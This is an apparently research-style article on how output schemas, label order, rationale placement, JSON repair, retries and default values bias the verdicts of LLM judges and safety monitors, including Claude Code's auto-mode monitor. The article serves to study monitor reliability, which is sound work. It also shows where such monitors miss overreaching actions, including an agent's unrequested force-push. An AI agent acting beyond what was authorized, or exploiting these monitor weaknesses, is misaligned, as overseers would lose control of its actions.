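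The option monitors most often lack is one for expressing doubt, such as "escalate". Suppose a model gives "escalate" a probability of 0.45, "allow" 0.30 and "block" 0.25. If the schema permits only "allow" and "block", the probability of "allow" rises to about 0.55 and it becomes the more probable verdict, even though the model's most probable answer was to hand the case to someone else. The recorded verdict would look the same if the model had been nearly certain.

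Adding a middle option can cause a different error, in which the model chooses that option too often. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 6,400 items from ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("Neutral"). The correct answers were almost evenly split among the three labels, but Jev chose "Neutral" 38.8% of the time, and 51.3% of its errors were wrong "Neutral" answers. This is only indirect evidence about an "unsure" option, because "Neutral" describes how the statements relate rather than expressing doubt. Still, a developer who adds an "unsure" option should check how often the monitor uses it on cases with a clear answer.

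Software that stores only the label discards the label's probability, which helps show whether the verdict is right. In Cook and Song's experiments, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher label probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. When the models stated their confidence in words or numbers alongside a full label, the figure was 61% to 66%. But the label probabilities differed from actual accuracy by an average of 22 points, so they are better for choosing which verdicts a person should review than for estimating the chance that a verdict is wrong.

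### The order of the labels

Many judges return a number, and the prompt explains what each number means. Reversing the scale, so that 1 instead of 5 means "very positive", should change the number but not the judgment.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested whether reversing the numbering of labels changes the ratings of ten frontier models. Each model read 25 examples and rated the sentiment of 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, once with the usual numbering and once with the numbering reversed throughout the prompt. After the researchers converted the reversed answers back to the usual numbering, the share of ratings that differed (the flip rate) ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. The flip rate counts a move from "positive" to "very positive" the same as a move from "positive"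 to "very negative", so many of these changes may have been small.

Wang and colleagues attribute all of these flips to the change in order because the software always took the most probable token. That is a little too confident for models that ran on outside services, which can still give different answers to identical requests. With random sampling turned on, the team found that running the same prompt twice changed between 0% and 16% of the answers, depending on the model, while reversing the labels changed between 9.5% and 21%. The effect of order was clearly larger than the noise for six of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the clearest result, with no flips between identical runs and 10.5% after the reversal. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the figures were 16% and 21%, a difference that could be chance.

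Changing the order of the options can change many individual verdicts while barely affecting average accuracy. Gao and colleagues gave nine models the same options in two random orders. On six tasks with graded scales, the two runs produced the same answer for only 58% to 78% of the items, yet shuffling changed average accuracy by less than one point. On three tasks with unordered categories, such as the topic of an article, the answers matched for at least 95.6% of the items. A verdict of "allow" or "block" may be closer to the unordered case, while a suspicion score is a graded scale, like the tasks with low agreement.

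There is no dependable fix yet. On Qwen3 8B, Wang and colleagues tried two published corrections for a model's built-in preference for certain labels, and neither reduced the flip rate. Combining answers from both orders lowered accuracy by about one point, but it doubles the number of calls, and the software still has to choose between the two verdicts when they conflict. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the released version of Laya changed its answer on 31% of items across 24 random orders. Training with shuffled options cut this to 11%, and a version that read the options in parallel never changed its answer. The parallel version requires a different model design, so it isn't available to someone who buys access to a general-purpose model.

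### Finer scales and unused scores

A scale from 0 to 100 seems to offer more information than a choice between two verdicts, but models may use only a small part of it. Gao and colleagues measured this with the effective number of labels,

$$N = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of decisions that went to label $j$. If a model uses five labels equally often, $N$ is 5. If it gives one label 90% of the time and another 10%, $N$ is only about 1.4.

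The nine models, including Jev, are built for classification and return a probability for each option without writing any text. On the 36 datasets with graded scales, the effective number of labels, $N$, in the models' decisions was 60% to 76% of $N$ for the correct labels. On the four datasets with unordered categories, it was 87% to 102%.

Harder tasks might explain that gap, so the researchers also divided the same scores into increasingly fine levels. They took 1,400 items from each of three sources, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is, and set the boundaries so that every level was about equally common. The effective number for Jev's decisions differed from that of the correct labels by 4.1% with two levels and by 45.6% with 14. On one toxicity task with 14 balanced levels, Jev put 66.2% of the items in the lowest level, which should have held about 7%. All nine models got worse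 between 2 and 14 levels, although the size of the change depended on how the researchers drew the boundaries. For KEV-9B, an open model of the same type, the difference rose from 3.9% to 25.1% with equally common levels, but only from 4.4% to 8.6% with levels of equal width.

The models' average probabilities mostly remained spread across the scale, though their decisions bunched together. Much of the loss therefore happens when the software keeps only the most probable level. Averaging the levels, weighted by their probabilities, might preserve more of the gradation, but Gao and colleagues did not test that. They trained two KEV models to use the scale more fully. Both improved on the kinds of data used in training, but on other graded tasks the larger model improved and the smaller one got worse.

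Monitors that write their scores as text may behave differently, but Stureborg and colleagues (2024), cited by Gao and colleagues, found that such models also leave much of a 1–100 scale unused. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 8B, cutting a five-level scale to three levels raised accuracy by 25 points and reduced label-order flips by 16 points. Some of the accuracy gain is automatic, because a random guess is more likely to be right with fewer levels.

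Bunched scores make a cutoff hard to set. Suppose a monitor's software approves only actions with risk scores below 80, as the early Codex reviewer did. If the monitor scored most doubtful actions either 75 or 85, moving the cutoff from 80 to 84 would change almost nothing, while moving it to 86 would let through every action that scored 85.

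## Whether giving reasons first removes the distortion

A mask that permits only "allow" or "block" prevents the model from writing anything before its verdict. A developer can partly undo this with a rationale-first format, in which the model writes its reasons first. This should help whenever a case needs working through, but there is little direct evidence on judges, and the two most relevant experiments have conflicting results.

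### What a verdict can depend on

A model chooses each token using only the prompt and the tokens already written. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ a rationale and $v$ a verdict. If the rationale comes first, the probability of a verdict is an average over all the rationales the model might write:

$$P_{\text{reasons first}}(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r)$$

If the verdict comes first, the model computes its probability, $p(v \mid x)$, before writing any reasons. It then generates the rationale from $p(r \mid x, v)$, which is conditioned on that verdict.

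Putting the rationale first may change how often a language model reaches each verdict, because only then can the model use the rationale to work out the verdict. A perfectly consistent reasoner would reach each verdict equally often in either order. In the earlier preamble example, the masked monitor chose "block" 40% of the time, although 90% of the answers that opened with an explanation concluded "block". If the schema required a rationale first, and those rationales led to the same conclusions as the explanations, the monitor would choose "block" 90% of the time.

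Putting the verdict first can also make the log misleading. Suppose a monitor gives "block" a probability of 0.75 and "allow" 0.25, and the software samples the verdict from those probabilities. One run in four will produce "allow", and the model will probably then give reasons for allowing the action. Someone reading those reasons couldn't tell that "block" had been more probable.

However, when the rationale comes first, an answer that hits its length limit is cut off before the verdict, as happened in the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

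### Six rounds of calibrating a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) measured the effect of making a judge in practical use give its reasons first. The judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Each round changed the judge's prompt and measured the mean error, which is the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference labels.

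| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for another kind of leak | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

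Round 6 did not change the rubric's wording, yet it was the only round to improve on the original rate of exact agreement. Wahi's explanation is that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but can't write the score before the rationale if the format forbids it.

The jump from 42.6% to 51.9% exaggerates the improvement, because round 5 was the worst of the six. The judge matched only three more repositories than it did with the original rubric. Even the five-repository gain over round 5 is weak evidence by itself. Even if all five went from wrong to right and none went the other way, a sign test would give p = 0.0625, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. Wahi ran each round once, on a single model family. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved Wahi's results by at most one case, so the improvement may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.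 Wahi considers repeating the work with other model families the most valuable follow-up.

The reference labels are another weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. A model scored the other 39, after Wahi tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The judge may therefore have moved closer to another model's scores rather than to an expert's.

Wahi also reports 80% agreement on a subset of 15 repositories used to tune the judge. If these were the 15 that the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of them but only 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. The 80% figure is weak evidence of how well the judge would agree with engineers on new code, because the judge was tuned on those repositories.

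### Services that change the order

A developer who asks for the rationale first may not get it first. The JSON standard defines an object's fields as unordered, so software between the developer's schema and the model can rearrange them without breaking the format.

Google's Gemini API used to reorder output fields by default. Its documentation, as quoted in the forum post *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, said that the API "orders properties alphabetically". In *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, a developer reports that the model wrote a country code before the field meant for working out the country, because "iso_code" comes before "reasoning" in the alphabet. The developer who posted *Output order in structured outputs* found "reasoning" placed after "primary_categories" and moved it to the front by renaming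 it "explanation". The branch monitor's schema would have kept its reasons first only because "rationale" happens to precede "verdict" alphabetically. A schema with the fields "reason" and "decision" would have put the decision first.

The independent developer writing on dylancastillo.co found that Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with constrained decoding than with unstructured output. The constrained output also lost the intended field order, which the developer called a "big design flaw". Some of the drop may therefore have come from the model answering before reasoning rather than from the token mask.

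Gemini 2.5 and later models now output fields in the schema's order, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). But *propertyOrdering property*, a documentation page for a related programming library, describes the developer's preferred order only as a hint that the model will try to follow.

OpenAI makes developers mark every field as required, so an optional rationale can't end up after the verdict as it can with Anthropic's API. A developer can imitate an optional field by allowing the value "null", but a model could then skip its reasons by writing "null" before the verdict. The tools around an API can also reorder fields. In *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a user of OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, reports getting "answer" before "reason".

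A schema can also make the model commit to a verdict before giving its reasons even when the fields seem to be in the right order. Google illustrates its announcement with a content filter that returns one of two objects. The object for spam starts with a "reason" field followed by the type of spam, while the object for acceptable messages starts with a "summary". The model must choose between the objects to write the first field name, so it classifies a message as spam before it writes the reason. A developer could avoid this by placing a single rationale field ahead of the choice.

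Anthropic warns that a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse the request, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead. Longer reasoning belongs in the model's thinking, which comes before the JSON object and which the mask does not affect. With thinking on, field order should matter less, because the model can work through the case before it writes any field.

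### A monitor that reasons only before blocking

Claude Code's auto mode provides figures from a deployed monitor. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the monitor's one-token first stage alone and for the full system, in which a second stage reasons before deciding:

| | Benign actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
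| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column covers 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and the last covers 1,000 generated attempts. The middle column covers only 52 actions, all of which went beyond what the user had authorized and which employees had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. The 6.6% figure may be an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number.

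Reasoning seems to have made the monitor miss far more dangerous actions. But the second stage sees only actions that the first stage wanted to block, so all it can do is confirm a block or overturn it. It can't catch anything the first stage missed. If the first stage misses a share $a$ of the dangerous actions, and the second overturns a share $c$ of the correct blocks, the whole system misses

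$$a + (1 - a)\,c$$

This total can never be less than $a$, however well the second stage reasons. With $a$ at 0.066 and a total of 0.17, $c$ is about 0.11, which means the second stage released about one in nine of the overreaching actions it reviewed. By the same kind of calculation, it released about 95% of the benign ones, so it was good at telling the two groups apart. For the synthetic data theft, it released about 4% of the actions that had been correctly blocked.

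None of this isolates the effect of reasoning. Anthropic told only the first stage to err toward blocking, so the two stages differed in caution as well as format. It also tuned the first stage to catch more of the real overreaching actions than the second. To test the format alone, researchers would have to ask for the same caution with and without reasoning, and run both versions on every action.

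The misses do show how a monitor can reason first and still go wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase), and the agent tried to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned and which can overwrite the shared history. Perhaps a monitor that reasons at length has more opportunity to justify an action this way, while one told to block when in doubt doesn't look for a justification. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to correct the error, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

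Later figures do not separate the two stages. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Most of the changes gave the monitor more context, such as whether a repository was public, so the improvement probably came from the added context rather than from a change in how the monitor answered. Both tests used different actions from the original 52, so neither result shows whether the 17% miss rate has improved.

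### A judge that gained nothing from thinking

The main contrary evidence comes from *AgentJudgeBench*, the test of judges on agents' tool-use plans. Verma and colleagues ran one judge, QwQ-32B, with thinking on and off. They tested it on plans from four models at three difficulty levels, with and without showing it the correct plan. In all 24 comparisons, thinking changed the judge's agreement with the scoring program by at most 0.3 percentage points. On hard tasks with the correct plan shown, for instance, agreement on SmolLM3 3B's plans was 77.2% with thinking and 76.9% without.

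The judge's prompt asked for each score before a one-sentence justification, so with thinking turned off, the judge had to choose a score before giving any reasons for it. If scoring first had distorted the scores much, turning thinking on should have removed some of the distortion.

But this task required little reasoning. The judge mainly had to check whether the right tools and parameter names were present and in a sensible order, and half the time it could compare them with the correct plan. The prompt also told it to favour full marks, which left even less to decide. Average agreement can hide changes in individual scores if some get better while others get worse. Differences this small would also appear if the model still reasoned with thinking turned off, so comparing output lengths would make the finding more convincing.

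That instruction made more difference than thinking did. In a separate test on hard tasks, where the judges did not have the correct plan, Verma and colleagues told them to start from a score of 0.5 instead of 1. Averaged over six judges, agreement rose by 5.6 points on SmolLM3 3B's plans and by 4.1 on Llama 3.1 8B's, but by no more than 1 point on plans from the three strongest models. The first stage of Claude Code's monitor had a similar instruction, but it favored blocking. When comparing formats, it is easy to mistake the effect of such an instruction for the effect of reasoning.

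Wahi's result and this one can both be right. To rate a repository's robustness, a judge may have to trace memory through the code and notice that it is never released, whereas many tool plans can be checked item by item. On reasoning benchmarks, too, thinking before a formatted answer helped much more than it did here. Writing reasons first would probably add little for a monitor that compares commands with a list of forbidden ones, but it could help much more when the monitor has to work out what a long script does. Neither experiment tested this directly.

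### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

A rationale written before the verdict may still have no influence on it. The model may already lean strongly toward "allow" when it finishes reading the transcript, then write reasons that fit. The text would look the same if the reasons had determined the verdict.

Wahi calls the rationales of score-first judges after-the-fact justifications. But Wahi measured agreement with the labels, which doesn't show whether the reasons determined the score once they came first. One test would be to replace the rationale with an argument for the opposite verdict and let the model continue from there. If the verdict almost never changed, the written reasons would probably have little influence on it.

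Another of Wahi's cases shows that a model's reasons can be only loosely connected to its decisions. A model reviewed contract clauses and explained its decisions, and a judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. An automatic optimizer then rewrote the reviewing model's prompt so that every explanation opened with stock phrases in the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not improve. Anyone relying on the explanations would have concluded that the reviews had improved.

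Thinking can widen this gap. If a monitor reaches a "block" verdict while thinking and then fills in a short rationale field, that rationale is a second account of the decision and may omit the consideration that mattered most. Software that keeps only the JSON object then discards the original reasoning.

A rationale can also describe the evidence accurately but support the wrong verdict. One of Wahi's judges examined a code library that silently discarded every error and contained hardcoded passwords for live systems. The judge noticed the error handling, praised it as defensive and gave the library 4 out of 5. Writing the rationale before the score would not have helped, because the judge had mistaken a serious fault for a strength.

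## Whether repairing malformed output preserves the verdict

Even a correct verdict from a monitor has no effect if the software can't read it. Many developers therefore repair malformed output automatically, and some regard this as no more than correcting punctuation. *A package to repair broken json strings*, written by the developer of the Python repair library json_repair, for example, calls models' mistakes "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content".

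Paul, King and Shokri (2026) point out in *RepairFormer* that existing methods for repairing damaged files often delete text or keep trying changes until something parses, so the result can be a valid file with a different meaning. They studied configuration, data and program files, but repair can change a monitor's verdict in the same way. If the repair step has to infer the verdict, it makes a second judgment, usually without the transcript.

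How much a repair can change depends on how much of the verdict the monitor has already written in readable form.

### Removing the text around the object

The mildest repair removes a Markdown code fence. Suppose the branch monitor writes `{"rationale": "May delete shared branches.", "verdict": "block"}` between two lines of three backticks. The software deletes those two lines and passes on the same object, so the verdict is still "block".

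Refusing to remove code fences can do more harm than removing them. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of judges' reliability, a parser that accepted only a bare JSON object rejected 211 of 612 responses, all because of code fences. It rejected 188 of the 306 responses to a neutral judging criterion but only 23 of the 306 to a strict one. The rejections stood because the study's output rules were fixed in advance, which is sound policy for an experiment. But a working monitor with this parser could lose a third of its verdicts, and how many it lost could depend heavily on how the developer worded the criterion.

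Models also write sentences before or after the object. Some software takes the first JSON object in the text and ignores the rest, which works only if the monitor doesn't change its mind:

```text
Draft: {"verdict": "allow"}
The user never mentioned the shared server.
Final: {"verdict": "block"}
```

Software records "allow" if it takes the first object and "block" if it takes the last. As a last resort, the parser in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of recruitment tasks, takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace. Here that text isn't valid JSON, so the parser would report a failure, which is better than silently recording a draft that the monitor had abandoned.

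Such rules can disagree often. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In one, models had to put a code for a vulnerability's severity on the last line, but the benchmark's software took the last such code anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a code. For one model, the figure was 96.5%.

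### Completing and converting values

Adding a missing brace is safe when the verdict is complete. `{"verdict": "block"` simply becomes `{"verdict": "block"}`.

Repair becomes dangerous when the output stops in the middle of a value. The introduction to *json_repair* lists truncated values among the faults the library fixes. Suppose the schema asks for a risk score from 0 to 100, and the output ends at `{"risk_score": 8`. Adding a closing brace gives a score of 8, although the monitor may have been about to write 85. With the early Codex reviewer's cutoff of 80, the software would approve the command.

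Adding punctuation can't recover the verdict if the output stops before reaching it, as happened in the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Some tools also supply missing values. *Crate llm_json*, the documentation for a version of json_repair in the Rust programming language, lists a feature that completes them with "sensible defaults". An empty string may be a sensible default for a rationale, but if a tool added the verdict "allow" to `{"rationale": "May delete shared branches."}`, the approval would have come from the tool. The original library can also use the developer's schema to guide repairs, but a schema lists only the permitted verdicts, not which one the monitor meant.

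Other repairs convert a value to the expected type. Changing the text "85" to the number 85 is harmless. But suppose the schema has a field named "allow" that must be true or false, and the monitor writes `{"allow": "false"}`, with quotation marks around the value. Python's `bool()` treats any non-empty text as true, so careless code would produce `{"allow": true}` and run the command.

Software can also replace a word outside the schema with the closest permitted one. This is usually safe for field names, because the value stays the same. In *GutenOCR*, Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues (2026) ran json_repair on the output of a model that reads scanned documents, then renamed fields whose names were nearly right. If the branch monitor wrote `{"decision": "block"}`, renaming the field to "verdict" would preserve its answer.

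Matching the verdicts themselves is riskier. Changing "blocked" to "block" is reasonable, but software that chooses the permitted label with the fewest letter changes would turn "disallow" into "allow", because that takes only three deletions. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompt wording affects judges, avoids this by storing the raw text of a malformed verdict and never changing it to the nearest label.

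An output can also be valid JSON and still contradict itself. Suppose the monitor returns the verdict "allow" but gives "allow" a probability of 0.4 and "block" 0.6. To repair this, the software would have to choose between the verdict and the probabilities. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests judges that return a probability for each label, counts such an output as an error and never repairs it or asks the judge again.

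### Searching the text for a label

When the software can't find a usable object, it can search the whole text for a permitted label, but it may then record "I would not allow this command" as "allow".

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) report making a mistake of this kind in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They were studying how often small models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their first results contained 190 CORRECT labels, 10 RETRACTED and none of the other two. According to these labels, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly before the user objected.

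The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts with wrong answers. Their parser searched for CORRECT first, and INCORRECT contains that string, so it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed it by matching only whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. They had saved the models' answers, so they only had to run the judge again.

Many pairs of labels carry the same risk, including "safe" and "unsafe", and "harmful" and "not_harmful", a label that Biskupski and Kleber used. Matching whole words would fix "unsafe" but not "I would not allow this command", in which "allow" is a whole word. Aamir and Bin Adil also found the negation problem when they compared their judge with a simpler grader that searched each answer for the correct name. When the answer was Mars, the grader counted "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct because it contains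 "Mars". Using the judge, which was told to assess only the final answer, changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other, and raised the measured rate at which the models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points. They checked the judge by reading samples but did not compare it with a full set of human labels.

A text search can even find an answer where the model gave none. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the length limit was too low for the service that ran GPT-5.4, so all 2,189 requests failed and returned error messages. The software searched these messages for answer letters and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a higher limit, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. In a monitor's pipeline, a search for the word "allowed" could similarly turn an error message such as "Request not allowed" into an approval.

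A careful search of malformed output can still recover many verdicts. In *EHR-Bench*, MiniMax-M3 produced valid JSON in only 298 of 872 responses. The benchmark gave no credit for verdicts it couldn't parse, so the model's verdict score could not exceed 34%. A later search was fairly safe because every response contained exactly one distinct verdict. Of these verdicts, 611 (70%) were correct.

Some researchers make that condition a rule. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, accepts "A/B/Tie: B" as a vote for B but rejects "A/B/Tie", which only repeats the options. It also rejects conflicting verdicts and never infers a verdict from free text. An equivalent rule for the branch monitor would accept "allow/block: block" and reject "allow/block". In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play a hide-and-seek game. They recovered a move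 from malformed output only if the output contained a single, complete final-action field, and they needed this repair for 24 of 5,000 decisions.

A distinctive marker around the verdict also makes the search safer. Biskupski and Kleber found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put their verdicts inside double square brackets when asked, while few consistently returned pure JSON. A parser can then read only the bracketed text and ignore an "allow" in the rationale.

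By contrast, a parser with many fallbacks can make it hard to tell which verdicts are guesses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a parser that strips code fences, takes the first object, renames fields and, if the output still can't be read, searches the text for a permitted label. It parsed all 72,620 outputs, but that figure doesn't show how many verdicts came from the text search or whether those matched the judge's actual verdicts.

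### Asking another model what the answer was

When simpler code can't parse a monitor's answer, a second model can rewrite it in the required format. Suppose the monitor writes, "This could delete colleagues' branches, though the user did ask for a cleanup." The second model might return `{"verdict": "allow"}`, even though the monitor never reached a verdict.

The instructions can limit this freedom. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) prompts a model to fix only the JSON and preserve the content "character-for-character", except where valid JSON requires changes. Software could check most of that by comparing the text before and after. *RPRA* (2026) describes its prompt for unreadable grades as asking the judge to "correct its evaluation". A judge prompted in those words might change the grade as well as the punctuation.

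Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, measured how much difference it makes to have a model extract the verdict. They asked 68 models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. Each answer had to begin with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" and then justify the verdict. A simple parser read the first line of each answer, and three other models read the same answers in full and reported whether each one concluded that the code was vulnerable. The code came in pairs, one version with a flaw and one with it fixed, and a model got credit for a pair only if it judged both versions correctly.

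When an answer had a verdict line, the readers' verdicts nearly always matched it. For the median model, two readers matched the line 99.9% of the time and the third, gpt-oss-120b, 96.8%. Using a reader instead of the parser changed the score by 0.1 percentage points at the median, but the changes for individual models ranged from −11 to +17 points.

The largest changes came from answers whose text and verdict line conflicted. One model, which its developers had altered to not refuse requests, wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of the pairs and scored 0.6%. The readers agreed with its verdict lines only about two thirds of the time and raised its score to 16–18%. One of the readers, gpt-oss-120b, lowered GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4%. When this reader disagreed, it nearly always changed "not vulnerable" to "vulnerable", so it was applying a stricter standard than the models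 whose verdicts it was supposed to report. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend keeping the simple parser and publishing how often a reader disagrees with it.

About 5,200 answers had no verdict line. The readers still gave a verdict on more than 99% of them, split roughly evenly between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". Many of those answers may have stated a clear conclusion in different words. But when Cichoń and Dmitruk used commercial models as readers, Grok 4.3 returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. The readers' prompt allowed only true or false, with no option for an answer that contained no conclusion. A monitoring pipeline with such a reader could turn a monitor's empty reply into "allow".

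The simple parser made errors too, but these were easier to fix. Ministral 3 8B often put its verdict in bold, and the asterisks made the parser miss the verdict for 14.1% of the code samples. A pattern that allowed for asterisks reduced this to 0.5% and raised the model's score from 8.3% to 11.4%, without using another model to interpret the output.

### How often judges need repair

With a strong judge, the choice of repair method may hardly matter. Berriche and colleagues used one judge model with a fixed prompt to grade ten models on 48,662 questions. When they parsed the 486,620 grading responses again, fewer than 0.01% needed tolerant parsing. The graded models followed the expected format much less reliably. One scored 0.3% on a benchmark when its whole output had to match the answer, and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with the answer.

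Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that the outputs of capable judges needed repair much more often. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite judged whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partially or not at all. The parser first tried to read the whole output as JSON, then looked for a JSON object inside it, and finally searched for the verdict alone. Of 7,200 outputs, 5,686 (79%) were whole JSON objects, 1,512 had an object embedded in other text, and 2 needed the search for the verdict.

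These results conflict less than they seem to. Nearly all repairs in Zhang's experiment only removed surrounding text, and the parser extracted a permitted label from every output. Zhang warns that this shows the labels were recoverable, not that the judges had followed the format. It also doesn't prove that each label matched the judge's verdict, although an error is unlikely if the text contains only one object.

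The need for repair also varied with the judging method. When the judges gave an overall assessment, 81% of their outputs were whole JSON objects, compared with 67% when they had to list and check the claims in both the answer and the reference. A parser that counted all remaining outputs as wrong would have put the second method at a disadvantage unrelated to its verdicts.

### Rare repairs and rare violations

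A low repair rate is reassuring only if the repaired outputs resemble the rest. Let $s$ be the share of all outputs that need repair, $b$ the share in which the monitor's verdict is "block", and $s_b$ the share of those "block" outputs that need repair. The repaired "block" outputs make up a share $b\,s_b$ of the total, and this can't exceed $s$, so

$$s_b \le \frac{s}{b}$$

If violations are rare, $b$ is small and the limit is loose. Trębacz and colleagues gave illustrative figures for Codex in which the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions. At the repair rate Xie and colleagues reported, about three of the 720 outputs would need repair. If all three were denials, the repair code would decide whether three of the seven actions the reviewer wanted to stop were actually stopped. The rate for Berriche and colleagues' judge was much lower, but a monitor that blocked only one action in 10,000 could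 match that rate even if every block needed repair.

This is the worst case. If malformed output were equally common for both verdicts, repair would affect only about 0.5% of denials at Xie and colleagues' rate. But there is reason to expect more of it in denials. A monitor that blocks a command is likely to quote it in the rationale, and commands often contain quotation marks, which break JSON unless the model escapes them. Difficult cases may also produce more malformed output. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary sentences into temporal logic, a formal language for how systems behave over time. Only 18.4% of its repaired formulas had the intended meaning, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. The paper's explanation is that harder sentences tend to produce the outputs that need repair, though the repair itself may have spoiled some formulas.

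The direction of the errors also matters. If all three repaired outputs in the Codex example were denials that the repair turned into approvals, the software would allow 43% of the actions the reviewer had denied. If all three were approvals that the repair turned into denials, the software would block about 0.4% of the 713 actions the reviewer had approved.

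## What retries and default values do to the record

When repair fails, a retry discards one judgment and accepts another, and a default value records a verdict that no model gave, though both look like routine error handling.

### Retrying until an answer is valid

Suppose that a monitor, asked many times about the same delete command, concludes "block" in 60% of attempts and "allow" in 40%. Its "block" answers quote the command, and the quotation marks often break the JSON, so only 50% of them are valid. Of its "allow" answers, 95% are valid. Each attempt then has a 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 chance of producing a valid "block", a 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 chance of producing a valid "allow", and a 0.32 chance of producing nothing readable. If the software retries until it gets a valid answer, it records "block" with probability

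$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.38} \approx 0.44$$

The recorded verdicts lean towards allowing, even though the monitor's judgments lean towards blocking. The log would still look normal, because the monitor really gave every recorded verdict in the right format.

In general, let $b$ be the share of attempts that conclude "block", and let $v_b$ and $v_a$ be the shares of "block" and "allow" answers that are valid. Then

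$$\frac{P(\text{block recorded})}{P(\text{allow recorded})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{v_b}{v_a}$$

Retrying therefore multiplies the odds of "block" by the ratio of the two validity rates. In the example, this ratio is about 0.53, which lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.79.

Most software limits the number of attempts, so the default value matters as well:

| Attempts allowed | "Block" recorded if the default is "allow" | "Block" recorded if the default is "block" |
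|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 62% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 46% |
| No limit | 44% | 44% |

Retries make the record more accurate if the default is "allow", although they never bring it back to 60%, and less accurate if the default is "block". With a "block" default, a single attempt gives 62%, which is almost right because nearly all the unreadable answers were "block" answers. Each further attempt gives the monitor another chance to produce a valid "allow". A developer who adds retries to a system that fails closed may therefore make it more permissive without meaning to.

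The gap between 50% and 95% is deliberately large. If 99% of "block" answers and all "allow" answers were valid, unlimited retries would record "block" 59.8% of the time instead of 60%, a difference too small to matter.

Retries don't bias the verdict if "block" and "allow" answers about the same action are equally likely to be valid. A network fault that is equally likely to interrupt any request meets this condition. So does a transcript so long that half of the monitor's answers run out of tokens, whatever their verdict. But if the number of attempts is limited, long transcripts will receive the default more often than short ones. Retries also can't favor one verdict over the other if the monitor reaches the same verdict every time. But if that verdict is "block" and the answer always breaks the JSON, the software will eventually record the default.

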